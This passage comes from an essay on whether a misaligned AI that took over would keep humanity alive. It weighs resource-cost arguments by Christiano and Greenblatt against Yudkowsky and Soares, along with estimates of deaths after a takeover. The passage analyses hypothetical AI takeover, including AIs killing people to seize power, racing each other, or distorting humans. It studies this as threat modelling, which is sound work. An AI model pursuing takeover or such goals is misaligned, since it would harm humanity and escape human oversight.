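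In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that such an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Sparing them would mostly mean a delay, and he guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He argues that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh the resources gained. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they barely care about.

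In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth.

Yudkowsky gives a similar figure for sunlight. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to whoever asks. An AI that doesn't care at all whether Earth gets sunlight has no reason to accept even a tiny loss to provide it. This refutes the claim that people are safe simply because the solar system is large, which was Yudkowsky's target, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who assumes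 that the AI cares slightly.

Christiano's argument has a different gap. Mohseni's bound depends on κ · x_h, the amount of its own goal that the AI gives up, and a tiny share of the resources can still be a large amount. A billionth of a billion galaxies is one galaxy, and an AI that values human survival at half a galaxy won't give up a whole one for it. If people need only a billionth of all resources, a partner weight of about 0.0000016 is enough at κ = 1,000, but the AI needs 0.61 again at κ = 1 billion and 0.999 at κ = 1 trillion.

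The form of the objective can close this gap. If the AI maximises the weighted product from the section on choosing an objective, a partner weight of a billionth gives people a billionth of the resources, however much there is to divide. A tiny weight is therefore most reliable when the AI's concern works like a fixed share of a budget. Human concern sometimes works this way, as when people give a steady percentage of their income to charity. Nobody knows which form an AI's concern would take, or whether that form would be consistent.

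A weighted sum can also keep people alive if the AI objects strongly enough to killing them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. But it gains only 10 points for each star that people get, so it would give them only what they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy. The commenter put the chance of getting such preferences from training at about 1%.

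Greenblatt lists cases where a small concern for people wouldn't be enough to protect them. The AI might be so impatient that it would lose far more than a billionth of what it values by waiting a month. Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that any one that paused for people would lose much of its share to the others. Or an AI might never get around to such a low priority, as often happens in human organisations. A small concern also gives people little protection from an AI that kills them to help it seize power. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days matters much more to one competitor than to AIs as a whole.

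If AIs take over, Greenblatt guesses that they are 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and that this motivation would not be enough about 20% of the time. After adding the other dangers, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes his notes as speculative and low-effort. The 85% also includes AIs that spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. This is also instrumental weighting, but the reason to spare people comes from a third party because people can no longer provide one.

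### Whether training would produce such care

Soares expects that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that survives great capability and reflection, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". In the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Resources for Chapter 5* describes AI as unlikely to care about people even a small amount, and *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

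Christiano explains why he disagrees in comments on another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argues that humans are the only highly intelligent minds we can observe, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want. Yudkowsky attributes this to many accidents of human history, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks that having many separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. He adds that AIs learn from human examples and that developers reward them for being kind.

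Neither side has much evidence. Humans are only one species, which is a very small sample, and kindness that developers reward may last only as long as the reward does. Language models' generosity in trust games changed with the prompt, so it reveals little about how they would act with great power. Christiano's argument makes it seem unjustified to be nearly certain that a far more capable agent would be totally indifferent to humans, but it doesn't show that the agent would be likely to care about them.

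Competition might not quickly remove care that takes so few resources. In Mohseni's selection model, a variant that gives away a billionth of its resources has a growth rate only a billionth per unit of time below that of a selfish variant, and a very small expected penalty on the selfish variant would cancel the difference. The danger is greater early on, when keeping people alive still takes a noticeable share of what an AI controls.

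### What the care would be for

An AI that cares about something like people might still not want for them what they want for themselves. Soares compares this with human concern for fish. Even if he could cheaply satisfy every fish's preferences, he might rather spend the money changing the fish into creatures that understood friendship. An AI could likewise replace people with a version it liked better, or grant their wishes so literally that they ruined themselves.

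Christiano answers that ordinary people who wanted to help another species would ask it what it wanted, and try something else if it objected. He thinks an AI would need only modest respect for people's preferences to avoid an outcome they consider as bad as murder. Soares still doubts that an AI's concern would include this kind of respect, but the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people alive and distort them rather than kill them.

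Another participant asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of human cruelty, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and says he disputes only the claim that it would not care either way. But if sparing people takes so few resources that a tiny preference is enough to make an AI do it, tormenting them might take just as few, and a tiny preference for cruelty could also be enough.

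Survival is also a much lower standard than Mohseni's, which requires people to live at least as well as they did before AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome between extinction and a fair share. A sufficiently dominant AI could keep humanity alive with a small allotment of resources, and even let it flourish within that allotment, provided it cared enough not to choose extinction. People might be richer than they are now, and so meet the no-agent baseline, but they would have no way to get a larger allotment.
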